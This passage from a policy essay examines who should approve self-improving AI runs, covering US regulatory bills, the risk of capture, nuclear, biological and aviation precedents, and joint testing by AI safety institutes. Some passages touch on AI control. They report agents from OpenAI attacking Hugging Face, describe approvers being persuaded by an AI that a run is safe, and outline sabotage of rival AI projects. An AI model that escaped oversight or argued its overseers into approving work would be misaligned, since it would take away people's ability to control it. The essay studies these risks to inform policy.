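Other members of Congress want the government to have broader powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to agreeing on a bill until disputes with Anthropic delayed it. The company objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to obtain injunctions, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*.

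### The case for a public regulator

A regulator acts for people who carry the risk but own no shares in the developer. Voters can replace the politicians who appoint the regulator, but they can't replace a company's chief executive or trustees. OpenAI agrees in its blueprint that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". Public officials may still decide badly, but the people who would suffer from a mistake have some say over who decides.

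Legal force also matters because a developer can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. To change a statutory rule, a company would have to persuade Congress or the regulator, usually in public. Employees who knew about an unauthorized run could report it as a crime rather than a breach of company policy, and engineers would have legal grounds for refusing to start one.

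The regulator could also treat domestic rivals alike. In a Prisoner's Dilemma like Conitzer's, neither developer can bring about mutual restraint by refusing alone. A regulator with authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could refuse all three, so a cautious manager would no longer have to worry about losing the lead to a domestic competitor. This advantage doesn't extend to foreign competitors, since no American regulator can refuse a run in China.

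A company that thinks officials have treated it unfairly can appeal to a court. This protects developers from arbitrary refusals and gives officials a reason to write down their evidence. The public has less protection from a bad approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone could report a serious incident to the government, but only developers would get a hearing. If the Secretary ignored a danger, there would be no order for a court to review. A consent power would be better in this respect because the regulator would have to publish or at least record its approval, which others could challenge if the law let them.

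### Do officials know enough?

Most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Amodei cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well. Khan finds the problem worse for self-improvement because there is no agreed way to measure it. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop the measurements with developers, using data they supply. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark "defines what counts as dangerous".

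Money is part of the difficulty. An early version of the Obernolte-Trahan bill implied funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan thinks salaries would strain that budget more than computing would, because running tests on a model is much cheaper than training one. The agency would have to recruit from the frontier developers, and many of its staff would expect to return to them. Rules on recusal and waiting periods before a return to industry would limit conflicts of interest, but would also make hiring harder.

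A national regulator would need to watch only about five companies, an advantage over regulators of most industries. Khan therefore suggests that officials could assess models directly instead of building a market of private assessors from scratch. The companies already hold much of the information a regulator would need. Chan and colleagues propose that governments require standardized reports on the share of research that AI performs, the pace of progress, and how the company decides to widen a model's internal use. A regulator that received these reports from every developer could compare them, which no single company's safety team can do.

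Officials could also leave the hardest work to the applicant. The FDA doesn't discover or test new drugs itself, but it can refuse one whose maker hasn't shown that it works and is safe. If a developer had to show that people could still understand and stop its next model, the regulator would need enough expertise to find flaws in the developer's argument, which is less than it would need to build the model. But the regulator would have to be willing to refuse when the science was immature, which at present might mean refusing almost everything beyond routine automation.

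### Can a regulator act in time?

In September 2026, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI safety laws wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could currently act. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they asked developers to agree among themselves on a pacing framework that third parties could verify. They still wanted governments to act, but thought only coordination by the developers could come soon enough.

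The FRONTIER Act's timetable supports their worry. If Congress passed it in January 2027, Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing assessors. The largest developers would then have a year from the first license to hire one. Even if Commerce met its deadline and issued a license the same day, developers might not have to hire an assessor until July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. The Secretary could issue emergency orders from the start, but for at least the first year would depend heavily on what the companies chose to reveal.

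A federal law could temporarily reduce oversight. Hashim reports that the FRONTIER Act would override the three states' frontier AI laws, and the bill gives developers at least a year to publish the frameworks that would replace them. Khan saw the same risk in OpenAI's blueprint. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state rule in force until the matching federal rule takes effect.

Delay within the approval process is easier to reduce. A regulator could approve a range of routine automation in advance and require separate consent only for large steps, such as starting a major training run or giving agents control over which experiments to run. It could review a large run while the company prepared it. If research accelerated so much that the important steps were small and daily, these measures wouldn't help, and the regulator would need inspectors with continuing access and the power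 to stop work immediately.

The wait for a regulator's consent can also give safety researchers time to work, and their employer would not fall behind its domestic rivals if they all had to wait too.

### David Sacks and regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term describes a regulator that comes to serve the companies it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is normal and that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. On this view, Anthropic wants rules that it can afford to follow and a smaller company can't. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* had predicted such accusations.

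This objection applies only partly to the bills. The FRONTIER Act's requirement to hire outside assessors covers only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so a start-up would be exempt until it grew large enough to challenge the leaders. Whether the requirement would then protect the incumbents depends on how much money and time compliance takes. An assessment that costs a few million dollars is trivial for a company spending $10 billion. But if it delays every major model by months, a newcomer that is already behind may suffer more than a leader that can release its previous model in the meantime.

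Capture can also make a regulator weak. In June, Anthropic asked for the government to have the power to block models. In the autumn it circulated a draft that made the power hard to use, and it reportedly resisted a stronger power in the Senate bill. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules against everyone. A less suspicious explanation is that the company had reason to fear an unfriendly government. Either way, a company can benefit from a plan that limits the regulator as well as from one that burdens competitors, and Sacks's charge covers only the burden on competitors.

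Sacks's charge supports keeping companies from writing the rules, but it is a poor argument for having no regulator. If nobody outside the company can refuse approval, the developer has at least as much influence over the decision as it would with a captured regulator. Administrative law offers some protection against capture by requiring agencies to publish proposed rules, take comments and explain their choices. Khan would let companies contribute expertise but have the public agency decide the final text of every test.

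### A government that slows everyone but one company

Officials might also use the power to reward a friend or punish an enemy. Anthropic had been in conflict with the Trump administration well before its draft bill. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that in June the company was fighting the Pentagon in court for blacklisting it as a supply chain risk. After the export control directive, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why the president would restrict Anthropic but not the chips that could help China build its own version, according to *White House’s Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026). The directive may have had a sound security reason, but without a published standard, outsiders couldn't tell whether the government would have treated another company the same way.

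The FRONTIER Act responds to this danger. The Secretary would have to notify Congress of each order within three days, publish final orders and give reasons. The bill would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A president could still restrict a model on another ground, such as foreign access to the technology.

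These safeguards protect against punishment better than against favoritism. Even so, the Secretary could halt a disfavored company for up to 45 days without a judge examining the evidence, because courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until a final one replaced it. The Secretary could favor a company simply by never issuing an order against it. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", and a developer whose research served a military program might argue that this exclusion protected it.

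If every developer had to apply for consent, favoritism would be easier to see, because officials would have to decide each application and explain why one passed and another failed. Favoritism would also do more damage, because an official could stop a company's work just by delaying its application. Fixed deadlines, published criteria and an independent commission with members from both parties would help.

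### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has already tried having one agency both promote a dangerous technology and keep it safe. In 1954, Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to both encourage and regulate the new industry. The commission was also responsible for making the country's nuclear weapons. Its members had staked their reputations on the success of nuclear power, though they owned no shares in the power companies.

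In 1956, a group led by the utility Detroit Edison asked to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers reported that they didn't have enough information to be confident that it could operate there without endangering the public. The commission issued a construction permit two months later. It reasoned that the reactor still couldn't operate until the commission found it safe, and in 1961 the Supreme Court accepted this approach. By the time an agency makes that second decision, however, the company has already spent the money, and the agency would have to explain the project's failure if it refused. Part of the reactor's core melted in October 1966, though the accident did not harm the public.

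Congress eventually concluded that the two jobs conflicted. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC, and in January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety while another agency took over research and development.

An AI regulator in the Commerce Department would face a similar conflict, because the department exists partly to promote American business and exports. Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary for AI Security would advise on emergency orders, but the Secretary could issue them without the Under Secretary's agreement. The wider government also wants AI for its armed forces and American companies to stay ahead of China's. Officials with no financial stake in a developer could therefore approve a dangerous run because, much like its managers, they feared that a rival would get ahead.

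Congress could give the power to a separate commission, but that wouldn't guarantee the commission's independence. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An agency responsible only for safety may also be too cautious, because regulators take the blame for an accident and get little credit for the electricity from a plant they allow. The NRC approved no construction of new reactors between 1978 and 2012. High costs and weak demand explain much of that gap, but critics also blame the agency's caution.

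## Why would a rival state distrust an approval given on the other side?

A rival state can't watch how the approver reaches its decision, and it knows that both the developer and the developer's government would gain if the self-improvement work succeeded. A national regulator serves a government that wants its own country to stay ahead, even though the regulator owns no shares in the developer. The United States and China both favor human control of AI, but they haven't agreed on what that control covers or whose approval would prove that it exists.

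### The view from each capital

Suppose Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approved a large training run that AI agents had designed. Officials in Beijing would see a redacted risk report at most. They would know that the two officers had nothing to lose by approving the run and might have lost their lead by refusing. Even if the officials believed the officers were honest, they might doubt that the officers understood the run. Conitzer warns that people who approve each step may lose track of what is going on and let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge who may never go against a program's "high-risk" label for a defendant.

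If the US Commerce Department approved the run instead, Beijing could worry less that Anthropic's share price had influenced the decision. But the US government treats its lead over China as a matter of security. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called that lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An official who agrees with him has a reason to approve a run that would leave China further behind.

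Washington would have similar doubts about a Chinese approval, and probably less evidence to test them. Chinese analysts can read Anthropic's securities filings and METR's criticism of the company, but American analysts have little comparable material from inside Chinese laboratories. The Communist Party also has authority over the regulators and great influence over the companies, so Americans would probably see little difference between a company's approval and a ministry's. Bessent said on September 8, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, 2026). Someone who holds that view would not be reassured by a promise of restraint from either a Chinese company or the Chinese government.

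### What Washington and Beijing mean by human control

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* describes their statement as brief and non-binding. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI. A Fudan University commentary, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the two sides were considering three risks, including an unexpected failure or loss of control.

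At their Washington summit in September, the US and Chinese leaders set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government's announcement still called it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House did not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would presumably count, but a decision to let agents do more of the research probably would not. The channel lets one government warn the other when something has gone wrong, but it does not require either to announce an approval beforehand.

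The two governments also described their aims differently. China's foreign ministry said Xi had told Trump that AI "must be kept under human control". *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that hours before they met, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

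Their accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, differ on the substance. Bessent announced an agreement that humans must be involved in any major military action. The Chinese state news agency's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention this. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and that Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation. A training run is not a military action, so Bessent's version would not cover self-improvement. The Chinese version is broad enough to cover it but doesn't specify which humans must be in control, so control by a developer's own engineer might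 satisfy it.

Sun Xiaobo, who coordinates AI affairs at China's foreign ministry, said in August that the world should not let "a few countries or companies" monopolize AI resources. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (Sun, 2026), he called the United Nations the main channel for governing the technology. A month earlier, Xi had urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, according to Renmin University of China (2026). These statements would be hard to reconcile with an arrangement in which an American company or agency approved self-improvement runs on everyone's behalf. But neither man proposed that the UN approve self-improvement, and the safeguards Sun listed for China were its own national rules.

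Some Chinese experts have gone further. Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan, who has chaired a national expert committee on AI governance, co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. The article argued that governments must be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to halt it if worrying abilities appear. Licensing would give each state the power to approve development, but only within its own borders.

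The two countries also disagree about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as standard practice. Outsiders cannot distill a model that its developer keeps private, so the dispute gives American companies another reason to reserve their strongest models for internal research, where China can see neither the model nor the approval.

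Chip controls add to the suspicion. The Commerce Department tightened them again three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including for Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Chinese commentators had expected more curbs. They thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage, according to Asia Times (2026). If each side sees the other's safety proposals as attempts to get ahead, it will probably see the other's approvals the same way.

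### The argument that rivals will resort to sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state may sabotage a rival's attempt at runaway AI research rather than let it finish. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They reason that if the attempt succeeded, its owner could gain an overwhelming military advantage, and if it went out of control, every country would be in danger. Either outcome gives other states a reason to stop the attempt before they know which will happen.

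In "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang say they think AI projects are easy to disrupt. A government could begin by spying, then have an insider corrupt a training run, hack a data center's power or cooling systems, and finally bomb the building. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe the great powers are already in it. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear what would provoke an attack, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections that use AI tools to protect confidential material. Chan and colleagues also want states to clarify whether and how they would deter another country from scaling up automated research.

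An approval that the rival could see might prevent an attack based on an exaggerated fear that the developer will lose control, but not one based on fear that the run will succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state will sabotage a run if it sees more than a 10% chance of disaster for itself, and that it currently puts the chance at 14%. If 12 of those points come from fear of lost control, a convincing approval might cut them to 3. The total would fall to 5%, and the state would hold back. But if the 12 points come from fear that the run will succeed and give the other country a decisive advantage, the approval would reduce only the other 2 points, perhaps to 0.5. The total would still be 12.5%, and the state would attack. To reassure it, the other government would have to limit what it did with the finished model, which a safety approver cannot promise.

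Being open about a program doesn't reliably deter an attack either. International inspectors were already monitoring Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz when the Stuxnet malware damaged about a thousand centrifuges there in 2009 and 2010. Experts widely attribute the malware to the United States and Israel. In June 2025 both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites that had been under inspection. The attackers feared what Iran would do later, and inspectors could only report what it was doing at the time. A public approval that gave the place and date of an AI self-improvement run would also help a saboteur plan.

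In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND doubt that MAIM would work as its proponents expect and question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an obvious attack. Under MAIM, a state would have to strike first, against research it might not be able to detect, without knowing whether the damage would last. The other side might treat the strike as the start of a war.

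In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that a runaway research loop is too late a trigger, because rivals might have little time to react once it began. He would draw the line earlier, at something easier to see. A rule requiring approval before a large run could provide such a line. But a state could announce its harmless runs and hide the others, so its rival would need a way to find unannounced runs.

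### The Biological Weapons Convention

States have relied on each other's private judgments about dangerous research since 1975, when the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. It bans developing or possessing germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same bacteria can be used to make vaccines or weapons, so the ban depends on purpose, and each government judges the purpose of its own work. The convention created no inspection body. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

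The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and greatly expanded its biological weapons program soon after signing it. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed as a civilian pharmaceutical organization. The whole program employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and for years some Western scientists found this plausible.

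Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program mainly from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes and fled to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four Soviet sites in January 1991, and a Soviet team toured American sites that December. The team included Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, who had believed that the United States had a secret program too. He wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the tour convinced him there was no American program, but that his superiors still wanted a report saying there was one.

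President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to let one another visit their non-military biological sites at any time, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. During visits in 1993 and 1994, Western experts saw Russian buildings and equipment that seemed to be meant for wartime production. The Russians made similar accusations after visiting plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer. The three governments never settled the rules for visiting military sites, and the process petered out in the mid-1990s. The US State Department still reported in 2024 that Russia had an offensive program.

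The United States also judged its own work. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how well it would spread its contents. Government lawyers had approved the project as defensive, although some officials thought it might break the Biological Weapons Convention. The lawyers may well have been right, but Russia could not have checked. In July 2001 the United States had rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that it would expose defense and trade secrets without catching determined cheats.

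The visitors of the 1990s could look at the same fermentation tank and disagree about its purpose. AI inspectors would find it even harder to tell what a facility is used for. A satellite can spot a large data center, but the chips inside can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a successor model in the afternoon. The Soviet case also suggests that a regulator's approval gives a rival little assurance if the same government can run a secret program outside the regulator's reach.

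### What could make an approval believable

Advance notice would be the easiest measure to adopt. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. Washington and Beijing could use their incident channel to announce large training runs in the same way. However, a hidden training run might never be discovered, whereas early-warning satellites would soon expose an unannounced missile launch. Advance notice also would not cover the gradual process of a company handing more of its research to AI agents.

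A rival state could check more if it sent its own observers. Under a 1986 agreement reached in Stockholm, states in Europe and North America had to invite foreign observers to military exercises involving at least 17,000 troops, and American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk the following year. Observers could count tanks without learning how to build better ones, but an observer who understood a frontier developer's training plan would learn what its competitors want to know. Anthropic, for example, would be very unlikely to show a Chinese official the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment.

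Observers from a neutral country might be more acceptable, especially if they reported only a few facts, such as whether the approver had seen the full evidence and had the power to refuse. But both governments would have to trust them, and both countries' intelligence services would have reason to recruit them. Few people outside the United States and China have worked on frontier models, so a neutral observer might also miss a flaw that an American or Chinese expert would notice.

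If both sides agreed on criteria, a rival would at least know what an approval was supposed to mean. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with incident sharing and norms for reporting early signs of an intelligence explosion. Americans disagree about going further. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain America's. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would turn talks about reducing risk into an arms control negotiation. A precise test for dangerous cyber abilities could also reveal which attacks a government fears most, and developers can more easily train their models to pass a published test. Vague criteria avoid these problems but leave each side to judge itself, as "peaceful purposes" did.

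Refusals would be more persuasive than approvals, because a government gives something up when it stops its own developer. If a regulator had approved all of its first 20 applications, a rival could conclude with 95% confidence only that its refusal rate was below about 14%. At ten large runs a year, gathering that evidence would take two years. An occasional refusal would show that the regulator could say no, but a government could stage one by having a company apply for a run the company didn't want. The rival might also learn from a published refusal that the developer had reached a dangerous capability, which would make the model a target for theft or sabotage.

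Military secrecy limits all of these measures. A government is unlikely to announce its classified AI projects, let foreigners observe them or publish a decision to stop one. If an agreement exempted those projects, a run the regulator had refused could continue in a government laboratory.

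## Could an international body rely on national regulators' findings?

An international body could reasonably rely on a national regulator's findings if it could repeat enough of the tests itself. It could retest a model's abilities or check how much computing power a developer used, but it could not measure what the developer intends or how carefully its managers weighed the risks. If the body relied on national findings, it would not need to hire a second set of experts for every developer, and fewer outsiders would see the developers' secrets. However, a mistake or lie in one national finding would mislead every state that trusted the body.

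### Four degrees of reliance

| Degree | What the international body does | What it costs | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Reads the national finding and acts on it | Very little | Any false finding |
| Peer review | Examines the regulator's staff, powers and methods every few years | A visiting team and some of the regulator's time | A capable regulator that lies about one run, or one that gets worse between visits |
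| Sampling | Repeats part of the regulator's work in some cases | Its own testers, with access to models and data centers | False findings outside the sample, and runs that nobody declared |
| Fresh assessment | Does all the work itself | A second full staff, more delay and more people who know the secrets | Undeclared runs, and evidence that the developer hides from everyone |

Peer review is better at finding weak regulators than dishonest ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs, has reviewed national systems for tracking nuclear material since 2004. It does this to help states, and only when they ask, according to IAEA (2021), so a government with something to hide can avoid review by not asking. Even a compulsory review would show only that a regulator could do its job well, not that it had done so for a particular training run.

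A fresh assessment may take less work in AI than in older industries. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took about half a person-year, so ten assessments of that size each year would need about five full-time staff. But METR worked largely from data that Anthropic had collected. A body that relied on no one else's data would have to run the benchmarks and trace the computer logs itself, which would take far more people.

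### How nuclear inspectors check a state's accounts

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspections, on standard terms set out in INFCIRC/153. According to an IAEA account, the basic idea was for a national organization to lay the foundations for international inspection as far as possible. Under paragraph 7, each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and the IAEA verifies the state's findings, partly through "independent measurements and observations". The IAEA must also take account of how well the state's system works, so good national accounts can reduce the amount of inspection but not replace it.

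The operator of a nuclear plant records its nuclear material, and the state reports the totals to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors then count items such as fuel rods and containers, measure some of them, and compare the results with the declared figures and the operator's records, according to NEI Magazine. Cameras and seals help show whether anyone moved material between visits. The IAEA also considers whether the state's accounting system is independent of the plant operators when it decides how much to inspect. If AI inspectors did the same, a government that let a developer's own committee keep the records would face closer inspection.

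Inspectors can work from samples because a bomb takes a lot of material. The usual formula is n = N(1 − β^(1/d)), where n is the number of items to check, N is the total, d is the number a cheat would have to falsify, and β is the acceptable chance of missing all the falsified items. If a store holds 200 containers with 1 kg of plutonium in each, a cheat would have to empty eight to get the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors would need to check about 50 containers to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the empty ones.

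AI findings are much harder to sample, because one false finding about one dangerous run could cause a disaster. With d = 1, the same formula requires inspectors to check 90% of the findings, or 18 out of 20. Sampling would therefore save little work on large runs. It would be more useful for evidence that a cheat would have to falsify in bulk, such as weeks of logs from thousands of chips.

The IAEA has exposed a false declaration through its own measurements. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. The IAEA analyzed samples and concluded that North Korea had done so several times. But inspectors had repeatedly checked Iraq's declared material without finding its secret enrichment program, which was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information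 and wider access, though only in states that accept it.

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, already had inspectors when governments negotiated the treaty. The Soviet Union objected that relying on Euratom's inspections would mean Western allies inspecting themselves. Under an agreement signed in 1973, Euratom kept its inspectors, but the IAEA verifies their findings and makes its own measurements. The two organizations duplicated a lot of work until 1992, when they agreed to share equipment and divide up tasks, though each still draws its own conclusions.

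Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission, not for the government whose plants they visit, so they are more independent than a purely national regulator. Argentina and Brazil, which had long been wary of each other's nuclear programs, got that independence another way. In 1991 they set up a joint agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. The IAEA verifies that agency's findings too. Mutual inspection would be harder for rival AI powers, because each would be showing its training methods to the other's experts.

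### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator that others rely on may itself rely on the company it regulates. That happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified in March 2017. The FAA had delegated parts of the certification to Boeing, whose employees made many of the safety findings on the agency's behalf. Other countries' regulators then accepted the American certificate with limited checks of their own. According to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021), Patrick Ky, director of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), said the agency's safety agreement with the United States, which took effect in 2011, had led to progressively less European involvement in projects that the FAA approved.

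The aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. During development Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and gave it more power over the aircraft, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know this. In a 2021 settlement with American prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials.

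On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The two crashes killed 346 people.

China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and EASA followed a day later. The FAA said it had no basis for a grounding, then ordered one on March 13. BloombergQuint's *Europe Says 737 Max Won’t Fly Until Its Design Review Complete* noted that, by convention, other regulators would have waited for the FAA. Two similar crashes within five months led China and Europe to stop relying on the American certificate before either had shown what was wrong with the aircraft.

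EASA then refused to let the FAA decide for Europe when the aircraft was safe. Its conditions for allowing flights again included a broader independent design review, a sufficient understanding of both crashes and adequate crew training, according to City AM's *Boeing 737 Max*. Ky said his staff had "started from scratch", re-examining the original safety assessment and the assumptions about how quickly crews would react, Aviation Today (2021) reported. They also ran their own flight tests. The work took about 20 experts about 20 months, according to EASA (2020).

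The FAA cleared the modified aircraft in November 2020, and EASA did so ten weeks later. The two agencies largely agreed, but EASA allowed pilots to silence a distracting false alarm and temporarily barred some high-precision landings. China did not approve the modifications until December 2021. EASA put a great deal of effort into reaching nearly the same conclusion as the FAA, but by then the FAA was under intense scrutiny, and its second review was much more thorough than its first.

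Congress kept delegation but restricted it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and company supervisors who interfere with their work face penalties. Before the FAA delegates findings about critical new features, it must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can change an aircraft's path without a pilot's command.

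A peer review in 2016 might well have missed the danger, because the FAA was probably the most respected aviation regulator in the world. Sampling would have worked only if the inspectors had happened to choose MCAS. They would have had a better chance of choosing it if every finding had named the person who made it, because they could have concentrated on those from Boeing.

An AI regulator would probably depend on developers even more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether the leading developers' safety claims are accurate. If a regulator passed on such a claim without checking it, an international body could mistake it for an independent finding.

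### Do the AI safety institutes' results agree?

Nine countries and the European Union already test AI models together through a network they formed in November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

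In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same version of Meta's Llama model. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) reports that the model initially scored 89.9% in Singapore, 94.8% in Britain and 96.4% in the United States on a set of school mathematics problems. The teams shared code and logs, and found that they had extracted answers from the model's output differently and allowed it different amounts of text for its reasoning. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%. If a safety rule had set a threshold of 92%, the model would at first have crossed it in Britain and the United States but not in Singapore.

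On a reading test, the scores were 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. This time the teams had deliberately written different instructions for the model, and the Americans had worked hardest to get good results. None of the scores was wrong, but when a test measures a dangerous ability, the highest score is the most informative because it shows what the model can do with a little help. A regulator that wanted a model to pass could put less effort into its instructions, and its test would still look competent.

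A second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, and the largest so far, tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the members except the United States took part. In one half, two models worked in nine languages on tasks that involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information. People and other AI models then judged whether the agents had behaved safely. In Farsi, the two AI judges disagreed with the people in 22% and 27% of cases. In French, the disagreement ranged from 10% to 34%, depending on the judge and the type of task. An international body that repeated a test with a different judge could therefore get a different result even if nobody had cheated.

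In the other half, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two models on hacking problems. They agreed on a common setup and then each changed different settings, so their tests were not independent. They found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions named a file that didn't exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Such faults can make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. Institutes that shared the setup would also share its faults, so agreement between their scores would not reveal them. The testers found the faults by examining transcripts of what the agents had done.

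Seah and colleagues' report also shows a risk in accepting a summary. In the detailed results, one model did worse when the testers made its output more random, and the other hardly changed. The summary of key findings reverses the two models.

These exercises were meant to improve methods, not to decide whether any model was safe. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agreed on its first guide to best practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide covers automatically graded tests of what models can do, but excludes tests designed specifically for agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave, all of which matter for AI self-improvement. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI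 measurement* (2026).

The members also have national loyalties. The US institute says it will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for high-quality measurement (NIST, 2026). The Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about biological weapons or hacking. That is sensible, but foreign testers can't repeat a test without the questions.

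### What others could re-test in AI

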